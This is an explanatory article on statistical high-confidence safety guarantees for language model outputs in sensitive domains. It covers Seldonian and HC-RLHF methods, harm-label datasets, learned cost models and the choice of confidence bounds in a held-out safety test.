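# High-confidence safety guarantees for language model responses in sensitive domains

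## What a high-confidence safety guarantee says

A high-confidence safety guarantee is a statistical limit on how often, or how badly, a language model's responses cause harm. It comes from a procedure that has at most a small probability, which the developer chooses beforehand, of approving a model that exceeds the limit. For example, a hospital might ask for a model that gives unsafe answers to at most 1% of patients' questions, and for a test that approves a worse model at most 5% of the time.

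Most of the demand for such guarantees comes from sensitive domains, where a single bad answer can harm someone, such as a wrong dose, a wrong court deadline or a careless reply to a person in crisis. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) names medical consultation, legal reasoning and educational support as areas where people already use language models. Mental-health advice is another sensitive domain.

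### Prompts, responses and human feedback

A prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out formally. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses, which researchers call the model's policy. The same question asked twice can get a safe answer and then an unsafe one, so a claim about safety has to allow for chance in both the prompts users send and the responses the model produces.

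A newly trained model only continues text. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score each response by how much people would like it. Training then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, because optimising for the score alone tends to make the responses worse.

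A single reward mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A clear and complete answer to someone who asks how to hide an eating disorder from a doctor is helpful in one sense and harmful in another. Chittepu and colleagues describe how this mixture leads some models to refuse too much and others to help when they should not. In Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, people label separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues keep the two sets of labels apart and train a cost model on the harm labels. They can then set a limit on harm that extra helpfulness cannot offset.

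### The two numbers in the guarantee

The simplest measure of harm is a yes or a no. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) writes it as a function that takes a set of safety rules, a prompt and an answer, and returns 1 if the answer is safe under the rules and 0 if it is not. The model's risk is then the probability that a random prompt from its users gets an unsafe response. (With a graded harm score, the risk is an average score instead.) The guarantee has the form

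Pr(risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The risk limit α is the largest share of prompts that a model may answer unsafely, so a model that does so once in every hundred prompts still meets a limit of 1%. The procedure that approves models can also make mistakes, and the confidence parameter δ caps how often it approves a model that breaks the risk limit. If δ is 5%, this happens in at most one run of the procedure out of twenty.

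α and δ can differ widely. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues imagine a program that classifies tumours. Its user might require that it call a malignant tumour benign with a probability of at most 0.1%, so α is 0.1%. The user separately chooses how sure to be that the trained program meets this limit, so δ doesn't have to be 0.1% too.

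The supplement to the *Science* article calls the meaning of the outer probability "a common point of confusion". The guarantee means that, over random draws of the data, the procedure has at least a 95% probability of producing a model that stays within the limit. It does not mean that a particular finished model is safe with probability 95%, because that model's risk is fixed, even if unknown, and is either below 1% or not. Thomas and colleagues imagine drawing many complete data sets from the same source and running the whole procedure on each. With δ at 5%, at most about 5% of those runs would produce a model that breaks the limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes the same point about calibration sets, the labelled examples that developers use to tune a filter. The limit fails only if the draw produces a bad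 set, which happens with probability at most δ.

The parameter δ limits how often unsafe models pass the test, not the share of approved models that are unsafe. Suppose a hundred teams each submit a model whose true risk lies just above the limit. With δ at 5%, around five of them might pass, and every approved model would be unsafe. How far anyone should trust an approval therefore also depends on how good the submitted models tend to be, which δ does not measure.

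### Four statements that are easy to confuse

A measured failure rate describes only the sample tested. If a developer tries 1,000 prompts and finds 8 unsafe responses, the measured rate is 0.8%, but another 1,000 prompts from the same users could easily give 0.4% or 1.3%. Putting a limit on the true rate requires an argument about sampling error.

An in-expectation guarantee limits the true rate only on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The standard example is conformal risk control, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). It uses a calibration set to choose how cautious a system should be, so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. The guarantee can therefore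 hold even if some calibration sets lead to too little caution, as long as others lead to enough extra caution to offset them.

In the tumour experiment of Angelopoulos and colleagues, a system marks the pixels of polyps in images of the gut, and the loss is the fraction of polyp pixels it misses. They set the limit at 10%, calibrated on 1,000 images, checked the result on the remaining 781, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, roughly 45% of the splits had a loss above 10%. Some of that spread comes from the 781 checking images rather than the calibration, so the share of calibrations with a true expected loss above 10% is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be small. The method is designed to keep the average close to the limit, and under mild conditions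 the expected loss at this sample size is at most about 0.2 percentage points below it. A hospital with only one calibration set could therefore exceed the limit even though the average over many sets does not.

A high-confidence guarantee caps the share of bad draws at δ. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) defines it in the form above and suggests 10% as a typical δ. To meet the guarantee, the measured loss must be below the limit by a safety margin. With that δ and 1,000 calibration cases, the simplest of the paper's bounds would certify a loss limit of 10% only for a setting whose measured loss is below about 6.6%. The paper recommends sharper bounds, which need a smaller margin.

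None of these methods gives a guarantee about one particular prompt. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who tells each patient what range of improvement to expect from a drug. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right for enough older patients. Without assumptions about how outcomes vary between patients, the doctor can guarantee each patient a 95% chance of a correct range only by giving ranges of infinite expected length, which tell the patient nothing. The nearest equivalent for a language model would probably be to refuse every question.

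Protecting every group also requires a much stricter overall guarantee. Barber and colleagues show that a method which must hold at 95% for every group making up at least a tenth of the patients can do essentially no better than one that must hold at 99.5% overall. Similarly, if a model's overall risk of an unsafe response is 1%, the risk could be as high as 10% for a group that sends a tenth of the prompts, and 100% for a group that sends one prompt in a hundred. Teenagers asking about self-harm might be such a group. A developer can test a known prompt many times, but can't know in advance most of what users will type.

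### Three hundred prompts and no failure

The smallest useful calculation needs only a test with no failures. Take 300 independent prompts from the population that the model will serve, and suppose that none of them gets an unsafe response. If the true risk were α, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − α)^300. A higher α makes a clean result less likely. Setting the probability equal to 0.05,

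(1 − α)^300 = 0.05

gives α = 0.0099, or about 1%. Any model with a higher risk than that would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. The developer can therefore claim a risk of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

Medicine has used this calculation for decades and calls it the rule of three, because the answer is close to 3 divided by the number of cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials. The rule works only for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other levels. At 99% confidence, the same 300 prompts support a weaker limit of about 1.5%.

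More confidence turns out to be much cheaper than a lower limit. These are the numbers of prompts, all without a failure, that the formula requires:

| Risk limit α | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Cutting δ to a fifth costs about half as many prompts again, while cutting α to a tenth costs ten times as many.

The formula can also be applied to δ itself, by counting runs of the whole procedure instead of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues set δ at 10%, ran their method 30 times and never got an unsafe model by their own harm measure. Thirty runs without a failure put the procedure's failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the 10% limit. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they made their training sets by resampling and the runs were not fully independent. All 30 candidate models also passed the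 safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

A 1% limit allows up to 10,000 unsafe answers over a million similar prompts. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 300 clean results aren't enough to tell. A yes-or-no count also gives a slightly misleading answer the same weight as a lethal one.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, and 300 rewordings of thirty questions do not count as 300 independent prompts. It also requires graders who can recognise an unsafe answer when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug trials, warns that seeing no adverse events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. When graders report no unsafe responses, the same question applies to how thoroughly they checked.

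Acceptable models can also fail the test. A model with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 prompts without an unsafe response. The guarantee limits wrongful approvals but not wrongful rejections, so a developer with a small test set should expect to reject some acceptable models.

### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians were making statements with two probabilities by the 1940s. Bates and colleagues trace their work to the tolerance regions of that decade, which are ranges that contain, say, 90% of future cases with probability 99%.

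Valiant (1984) introduced this idea to machine learning theory in *A Theory of the Learnable*. He called a class of programs learnable if an algorithm could, with high probability, find a program that is wrong on only a small fraction of cases, whatever the distribution of those cases. This is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where "approximately" corresponds to α and "probably" to δ. Valiant illustrated it with an urn of marbles of a known number of types. A large enough random sample will, with more than 99% probability, include the types of all but 1% of the marbles. For ten types, his bound is about 2,900 draws. He used one parameter for both probabilities to keep the results simple, but noted that two would be more precise.

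PAC theory mostly concerned prediction errors. The Seldonian framework extended this kind of guarantee to whatever behaviour a user wants to rule out. It first appeared in a preprint by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, and the *Science* article followed two years later. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In Asimov's fictional universe, strict laws of robotics fail to control machines, and Thomas and colleagues blame the failure on the lack of any probabilities in those laws. Their preprint concedes that nobody can guarantee, in general, that undesirable behaviour will never occur. The user supplies a function g that is above zero when a model behaves unacceptably, and the designer of the algorithm has to ensure that

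Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm a produces from it. Setting g to the risk minus α gives the guarantee in its earlier form. An algorithm may also return No Solution Found when the data cannot support the claim.

One of their demonstrations concerned insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A conventional algorithm often proposed dosing rules that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective included a penalty for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. RLHF with a single reward discourages harm in roughly the same way as that penalty, which helps explain why the framework later appealed to people who train language models.

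From 2021, work on calibration brought similar guarantees to models that someone else has already trained. Bates and colleagues published their method in January 2021, and *Learn then Test* (2021) followed in October. In 2025, Chittepu and colleagues applied the Seldonian constraint to RLHF. They describe their algorithm as the first such algorithm with safety guarantees, which hold if the distribution of users' prompts stays the same after release. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the in-expectation guarantee to the distribution of a policy's actions.

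Thomas and colleagues (2019) call an algorithm "Seldonian" only if its guarantee holds without doubtful assumptions, and "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on approximations such as Student's t-test. They add that an algorithm should not qualify as Seldonian simply by assuming that averages follow a normal distribution. Chittepu and colleagues (2025) make that assumption in their main theorem. They note that a stricter bound could replace the t-test if the harm scores are bounded, but by the 2019 definitions the method as they ran it is quasi-Seldonian, and its confidence level of 1 − δ is approximate.

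## From human labels to a harm score

Chittepu and colleagues guarantee a limit on an average harm score, which is computed by a neural network trained on labels that people gave to questions and answers. The guarantee's meaning therefore depends on what those people judged and how training turned their judgements into numbers.

### Who labelled what

Much of the public data comes from a group at Peking University. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took questions that other researchers had written to provoke harmful answers and used Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to generate several answers to each. More than 70 crowdworkers, all with a college-level education and good English, then labelled the results in two stages.

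In the first stage, crowdworkers read a question and one answer and checked the pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation, self-harm, child abuse, and misinformation about ethics, law and safety. A pair counts as safe only if it carries no risk in any category. The crowdworkers judged the answer in light of the question, so a pair with an alarming question can still be safe if the answer steers the user away from danger.

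In the second stage, annotators ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Safe answers always had to rank as less harmful than unsafe ones.

The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels, about 55% of them "unsafe", and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The safety labels cover only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, because more than three crowdworkers on average labelled each pair. These pairs contain 16,851 distinct questions. The crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. If these figures count agreement between two people, random answers would agree about 50% of the time on each task. The harmlessness comparisons, which later train the cost model, are therefore a much weaker signal than the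 yes-or-no safety labels.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same two stages and the same 14 categories over three rounds of training. Each prompt received three to six answers, giving 3 to 15 pairs to compare. An annotation company found about 200 candidates, and the researchers kept the 70 who matched their answer key at least 90% of the time. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The higher agreement supports separating the two questions, although the gain is modest.

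The researchers also checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. This is hard to reconcile with the lower figure, because two people who each match the researchers on 90% of two-way choices must match each other on at least 80%. Perhaps the researchers approved some labels in close cases where they would have chosen differently, or the lower figure includes work that they later rejected.

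A newer data set, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), also labels severity, using three levels alongside 19 categories of harm. It contains 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, most of which language models had written, and 166,800 comparisons. More than 28 annotators worked jointly with an AI system, and the researchers credit this approach with making the labels more consistent. Greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy, though, because people who see the same AI suggestion may agree more often even when it is wrong.

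Neither list has a separate category for clinical or legal errors. A wrong dose could count as misinformation about safety in the older list, or as physical harm in the newer one. But someone would have to notice the error, and the crowdworkers were qualified in English rather than medicine.

### How comparisons become scores

A comparison only says which of two answers is worse. To get a score for each answer, researchers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write C(x, y) for the cost, or harm score, of answer y to prompt x, and let y+ be the answer that people judged more harmful and y− the other one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that

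Pr(people judge y+ more harmful than y−) = σ(C(x, y+) − C(x, y−))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal costs, people are equally likely to pick either as the worse one. A gap of 1 means that they pick the costlier answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The cost model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

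−log σ(C(x, y+) − C(x, y−))

The loss is 0.13 if the cost model scores y+ two units above y−, and 2.13 if it scores y+ two units below. Training therefore pushes the costs of the two answers apart in the direction people chose.

A large gap in cost between two answers means that people reliably agree on which is worse, not that one is much worse. If nearly everyone agreed that a rude reply to a baking question is worse than a polite one, the model would give the two very different costs. It would give almost the same cost to two lethal pieces of medical advice if people split evenly over which is worse. An average of such costs therefore measures harm only indirectly.

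### Where zero lies

The loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Take any function f of the prompt alone and define a new cost C′(x, y) = C(x, y) + f(x). Then

C′(x, y+) − C′(x, y−) = C(x, y+) + f(x) − C(x, y−) − f(x) = C(x, y+) − C(x, y−)

so the loss is exactly the same for C′ as for C. Here is an invented example, in which f is −5 for a question about a drug dose and +3 for a question about bread:

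| Question | Answer | Cost C | Cost C′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | Correct | −1 | −6 |
| Drug dose | Dangerous | +3 | −2 |
| Bread | Polite | −4 | −1 |
| Bread | Rude | −2 | +1 |

Both columns fit any set of comparisons equally well, because the gaps are 4 and 2 in each. But if zero separates safe from unsafe, the first column scores only the dangerous dose as unsafe, and the second scores only the rude remark about bread as unsafe. More comparisons of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The rule that safe answers rank above unsafe ones doesn't help either, because the loss uses only the order of the answers, not the boundary between safe and unsafe.

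Dai and colleagues fix the zero point with the yes-or-no labels. They give each answer a sign s, which is +1 if people labelled it unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe, and they add a term for each of the two answers. The loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(C(x, y+) − C(x, y−)) − log σ(s₊ · C(x, y+)) − log σ(s₋ · C(x, y−))

The extra terms in effect compare each answer with an imaginary one that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An unsafe answer should score as more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe answer as less harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same comparison and defines an answer as safe exactly when its cost is zero or less.

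With these terms, shifting the scores now changes the training loss. For an unsafe answer with a cost of +2, the extra term is 0.13. After a shift of −5, the cost is −3 and the term rises to 3.05. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, depending on the round, so zero is an imperfect boundary between the two, but one that people can check.

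Chittepu and colleagues leave out the extra terms, objecting that they artificially inflate the cost of harmful answers and deflate the cost of harmless ones. The terms do have that effect, but they also use the safety labels to make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues still test their models against a cost threshold τ of 0, the value that Safe RLHF uses.

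A candidate model with an average cost of +1 on the test prompts fails. If we subtract 5 from every cost, the average becomes −4 and the model passes comfortably, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the spread of the scores or the margin for sampling error. The model's responses and the cost model's loss are unchanged. The theorem and its assumptions hold for either version of the cost. It limits the average of whatever number the cost model produces, but the published loss gives no reason to read an average below zero as "safe".

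This is a deduction from their published loss. In practice, training has to settle on some zero point, which the network's starting weights and the details of the optimisation will influence. The released code could also contain a term that anchors it but that the paper leaves out. One candidate is a penalty that Dai and colleagues describe in an appendix, where they add 0.01 times the squared cost to the loss in their second and third rounds to make training more stable. Chittepu and colleagues write their loss without this penalty, but they use the Safe RLHF hyperparameters unless they state otherwise, so they may have included it.

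The penalty alone would fix the zero point, because adding the same constant to the costs of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the comparison loss. The sum of squared costs is smallest when that constant makes the costs average zero. If the network were flexible enough to adjust each prompt separately, zero would therefore mark the average training answer to that prompt. In BeaverTails, the data set that Chittepu and colleagues cite for their cost model, more than half of the safety labels were "unsafe". A model could then meet the threshold by being slightly less harmful, on average, than answers that people had often judged unsafe.

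Some of their results don't depend on the zero point. They tried thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. They scored both methods with the same cost model, and on the same prompts an offset moves both averages by the same amount. The advantage over Safe RLHF at those two thresholds is therefore real by the cost model's measure, although one run at each threshold is thin evidence.

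The absolute values mean much less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 12 between two answers to the same prompt corresponds to odds of about 160,000 to 1 that people would call the one with the higher cost worse. Yet if all comparisons were equally hard, the 60.91% agreement in BeaverTails would imply a typical gap of only about 1. An average cost of −12 therefore probably reflects the offset, or an overconfident network, more than human judgement. Similarly, in the 30 runs where every candidate model passed at a threshold of 0, the models may have been harmless or the zero point may have been lenient.

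One repair is to bound a difference in cost instead. A developer could choose a reference answer y_ref for each test prompt, perhaps from the model already in use, and compute C(x, y) − C(x, y_ref), which cancels any f(x). The result would be a high-confidence claim that the new model is less harmful on average than the old one, as the cost model measures harm. This is weaker than a claim of safety, since the old model may have been harmful, but comparisons can support it. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents an algorithm for a related problem. It uses preference data to give high-confidence guarantees on a policy's performance, without direct access to the true reward.

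### What a bound on each score would mean

With yes-or-no labels, the average score is the rate of unsafe responses, which a hospital manager can understand and a second team can check. The rate still depends on the labelling rule. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) labels every response as unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intent. Under that rule, an explanation of how attackers break into servers is unsafe even if an administrator needs it to defend a server. Two models that both meet a 1% limit could behave very differently if their developers used different rules.

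Pandit and colleagues train their cost model only on yes-or-no labels, so that it outputs a number between 0 and 1. They argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words rather than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer is to call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's model scores this harmless answer at 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while theirs scores it at 0.05. They chose the examples, so these show that the error occurs but not how often. In a hospital, it would matter more if the model scored a harmful answer as safe, which could happen when a wrong dose is given in calm, polite prose with no alarming words.

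There is also evidence against relying on yes-or-no labels in training. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the output of a safety classifier, training reduced harm much less. With their classifier, Pandit and colleagues report far better results than Safe RLHF, but they also changed the training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

Severity grades carry more information than a yes-or-no label, but averaging them into a harm score requires choosing a weight for each grade. If harmless answers score 0 and the three levels of harm score 1, 2 and 3, an average of 0.03 could mean that 3% of responses do minor harm or that 1% do severe harm. The score also depends on how the grades are defined. In PKU-SafeRLHF, minor harm is short-term and passes without outside help. Moderate harm can include severe harm to individuals that requires professional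 intervention, while severe harm typically affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. Advice that kills one patient would most naturally count as moderate, so a medical developer would need a different scale. The developer could avoid choosing weights by setting a separate limit on the rate of each grade.

Grading severity automatically is also harder than sorting safe from unsafe. The classifier Ji and colleagues trained on these labels identified 94% of the unsafe pairs, but it labeled only 64% of the severe ones as severe.

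The table compares what follows if a test succeeds in bounding the average of each score.

| Harm score | Bound on the average | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label (0 or 1) | 0.01 | At most 1 response in 100 is unsafe under the labelling rule |
| Severity grade (0 to 3) | 0.01 | At most 1 in 100 does any harm, and at most 1 in 300 does severe harm |
| Classifier output (0 to 1) | 0.01 | At most 1 in 50 scores 0.5 or more |
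| Learned cost with sign terms | 0 | No rate follows, but zero marks the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe |
| Learned cost from comparisons alone | 0 | No rate follows, and zero has no fixed meaning |

In the first three rows, a low average limits the rate of high scores because no score can fall below zero. A learned cost can be negative, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 90 responses have a cost of −2 and the other 10 have a cost of +15, the average is −0.3 and the model meets a threshold of 0, even though a tenth of its responses are far above it.

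A developer can use the learned cost to guide training, where a detailed signal helps, and then test the finished model by having people give yes-or-no labels to its responses to fresh prompts. This labelling is expensive because every new candidate model writes new responses. A cost model can score 4,000 test responses, the number Chittepu and colleagues used, at almost no expense. Many hospitals could afford to have people label about 300 responses, the minimum for a 1% limit, but a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 for every candidate. That expense makes an automatic grader tempting, even though it makes mistakes.

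## The held-out safety test

A developer can score only a sample of the responses a model will give. The safety test uses those scores to draw a conclusion about the average score over all prompts, and it approves an unsafe model with probability at most δ. The procedure is nearly the same whether the scores are yes-or-no labels from clinicians or numbers from a cost model.

### From prompts to a decision

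Chittepu and colleagues call their algorithm High-Confidence Safe RLHF, or HC-RLHF. It follows a procedure that many earlier Seldonian algorithms share. For a language model, the steps are:

1. Split the available prompts at random into a training part and a test part, and put the test part away.
2. Train one candidate model, using only the training part.
3. Send each test prompt to the candidate model and record its response.
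4. Score each response and subtract the limit, which is τ for a learned cost and α for a yes-or-no label.
5. From these differences, compute an upper confidence bound on their true average.
6. Return the model if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* warns that this is not the only Seldonian algorithm, since any procedure that meets the constraint qualifies.

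In step 3, the responses must come from the model as it will be deployed, with the same system prompt and sampling settings, because changing either one changes the distribution of responses. The test also requires independent scores. Scores for responses to the same prompt are not independent, so a developer who collects ten responses to each of 400 prompts can average the ten scores for each prompt and use the 400 averages as the scores.

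The best way to divide the data is an open question. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, a page of example code, uses 40% of the data to choose the candidate and 60% to test it, and calls this split arbitrary. Too little training data produces a poor candidate, and too little test data makes the bound so loose that even a good candidate fails. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the test. A small test share makes sense when training a language model takes so much data. If clinicians have to label every response, their time will probably determine the size of the test.

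### Why an unsafe model rarely passes

The function g(θ) is the true average cost of a model θ minus the threshold τ, so a model is unsafe if g(θ) is above zero. The candidate model is θ_c, and U is the upper confidence bound from the test.

Suppose first that training has finished and θ_c is fixed. The test prompts played no part in choosing it, so they are an ordinary random sample for the purpose of measuring it. A valid upper confidence bound then lies below the true value with probability at most δ:

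Pr(U < g(θ_c)) ≤ δ

The procedure returns an unsafe model only if g(θ_c) > 0 and U ≤ 0. Whenever both are true, U is below g(θ_c). Therefore

Pr(g(θ_c) > 0 and U ≤ 0) ≤ Pr(U < g(θ_c)) ≤ δ

This holds for every candidate that training might have produced, so it also holds when the candidate is random. Chittepu and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove their main theorem, that HC-RLHF satisfies the Seldonian constraint, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, if the average score in the test is normally distributed. They define g as zero for No Solution Found, so returning no model always counts as safe.

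*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as replacing Safe RLHF's constraint on the expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee. That guarantee still applies to an expected cost, though.

The proof assumes nothing about how the model was trained. The UMass tutorial likewise says that the guarantee holds however the developer chose the candidate, as long as the test data had no influence on the choice. A hospital could therefore run the test on a model it bought from a vendor, if the vendor has never seen the test prompts. *Conformal Policy Control* objects that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that a third party has already trained. That is right in the sense that the test can only accept or reject such a model, not make it safer.

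The split is essential because a search over many models will find some that look safe by luck. Suppose an algorithm computes an upper bound for every possible model on the same data and then picks the most helpful one whose bound is below zero. Thomas and colleagues show in their supplement that the probability of picking an unsafe model can be as large as δ times the number of possible models, up to 1. With δ at 10%, ten models are enough to reach a probability of 1 in the worst case. A language model has billions of adjustable weights, so this kind of search offers no useful guarantee.

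A developer can set several limits at once without using a smaller δ for each. For example, they might set one limit for minor harm and a stricter one for severe harm, and require the candidate to pass both tests. A model that breaks either limit has to pass the test for that limit before the procedure can return it, and this happens with probability at most δ. However, each added test gives an acceptable model another chance to fail.

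### Two gaps in the printed algorithm

The version of HC-RLHF that Chittepu and colleagues published differs from the six steps in two places. Their safety test scores pairs of prompts and responses from the held-out set, with no step in which the candidate model generates responses. If the responses were the ones already stored in the data set, every candidate would get the same scores and the same result, even one that answered every question dangerously.

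The proof requires the expected score of each pair to equal the candidate's average cost, which is true only if the candidate wrote the responses. Chittepu and colleagues say elsewhere that their data set consists of prompts, so they most likely meant the candidate to respond to the held-out prompts and left this step out of the listing.

The second gap is that the paper defines g as the average cost minus the threshold τ, but the printed test computes a bound on the cost itself and compares it with zero. The two agree when τ is 0. With τ at −12, the strictest threshold tried, a model with an average cost of −1 could pass the printed test even though it misses the threshold by 11. Subtracting τ from each score, as in step 4, fixes this. Both gaps look like slips of notation and neither undermines the method, but a safety test built from the paper needs both corrections.

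### Four upper confidence bounds

The proof works with any valid upper confidence bound, so the developer has to choose one. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be n independent scores, with average Z̄ and sample standard deviation s. Each of the four bounds below requires a different assumption about these scores.

**Student's t.** HC-RLHF uses

U = Z̄ + t · s/√n

where t is the point that a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. For large n and δ = 10%, t is about 1.28. The bound is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. For other distributions it relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores become approximately normal.

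**Hoeffding's inequality.** If every score must lie between a and b, then

U = Z̄ + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

is valid for any distribution and any sample size. It ignores the standard deviation, and so allows for the most spread-out scores that could fit in the range. Chittepu and colleagues give this bound in an appendix as an alternative to the t bound.

**The exact binomial bound.** If the scores are yes-or-no labels and k of the n responses are unsafe, U is the risk p at which a sample would contain k or fewer unsafe responses with probability exactly δ:

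Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i responses out of n. With k = 0, this reduces to the formula for a test with no failures. The general formula requires only independent labels, and it also works when the test finds some unsafe responses. To show a risk of at most 1% at 90% confidence, a developer needs 230 prompts with no unsafe response, 388 with one, or 531 with two.

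**The empirical Bernstein bound.** Maurer and Pontil's version also requires a known range from a to b, but it uses the standard deviation:

U = Z̄ + s · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7(b − a) · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With many scores and a small standard deviation, the bound is therefore much tighter than Hoeffding's. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes this advantage and presents another method whose bounds are often tighter still.

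That method imagines a gambler who bets against a claim about the average. Suppose the claim is that the risk of an unsafe response is at least m. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before seeing each label, chooses a stake λ. The label Z, which is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, then multiplies the money by

1 + λ(m − Z)

A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the risk is below m, gaining money on each safe response and losing money on each unsafe one. If the risk is m or higher, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. With δ at 10%, a gambler who turns 1 unit into 10 has good evidence that the risk is below m. The upper confidence bound is the largest m for which the gambler's money never reaches 1/δ units.

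The largest allowed stake is 1/(1 − m), which multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m) after each safe response. After n safe responses in a row, the money reaches 1/δ exactly when m = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the exact binomial bound for a test with no failures. A single unsafe response would bankrupt a gambler who stakes this much, so practical strategies stake less. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that betting intervals have no closed formula, so they must be computed numerically.

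### One set of scores, two verdicts

Suppose that a cost model scores 4,000 test responses. The average is −0.2, the standard deviation is 3, the scores can range over 30 units, and the developer has chosen τ = 0 and δ = 10%. The t bound is

−0.2 + 1.28 × 3/√4,000 ≈ −0.14

so the model passes. Hoeffding's bound is

−0.2 + 30 × √(ln 10/8,000) ≈ +0.31

so the same model fails. Both calculations are correct. Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that pile up at the two ends of the range, which would give a standard deviation of 15. The sample shows a standard deviation of 3, but the formula has no place for that information.

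The empirical Bernstein bound for the same scores is about −0.03, so the model passes narrowly. This bound is useful because it assumes the scores have a known range but doesn't assume they are normally distributed. With the same mean and standard deviation, the model would have passed with about 370 scores under the t bound, about 3,100 under the empirical Bernstein bound, and about 25,900 under Hoeffding's bound.

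A developer should choose the bound before looking at the scores. Anyone who computes every bound and reports whichever one passes will nearly always report the t bound, along with any errors caused by its assumption.

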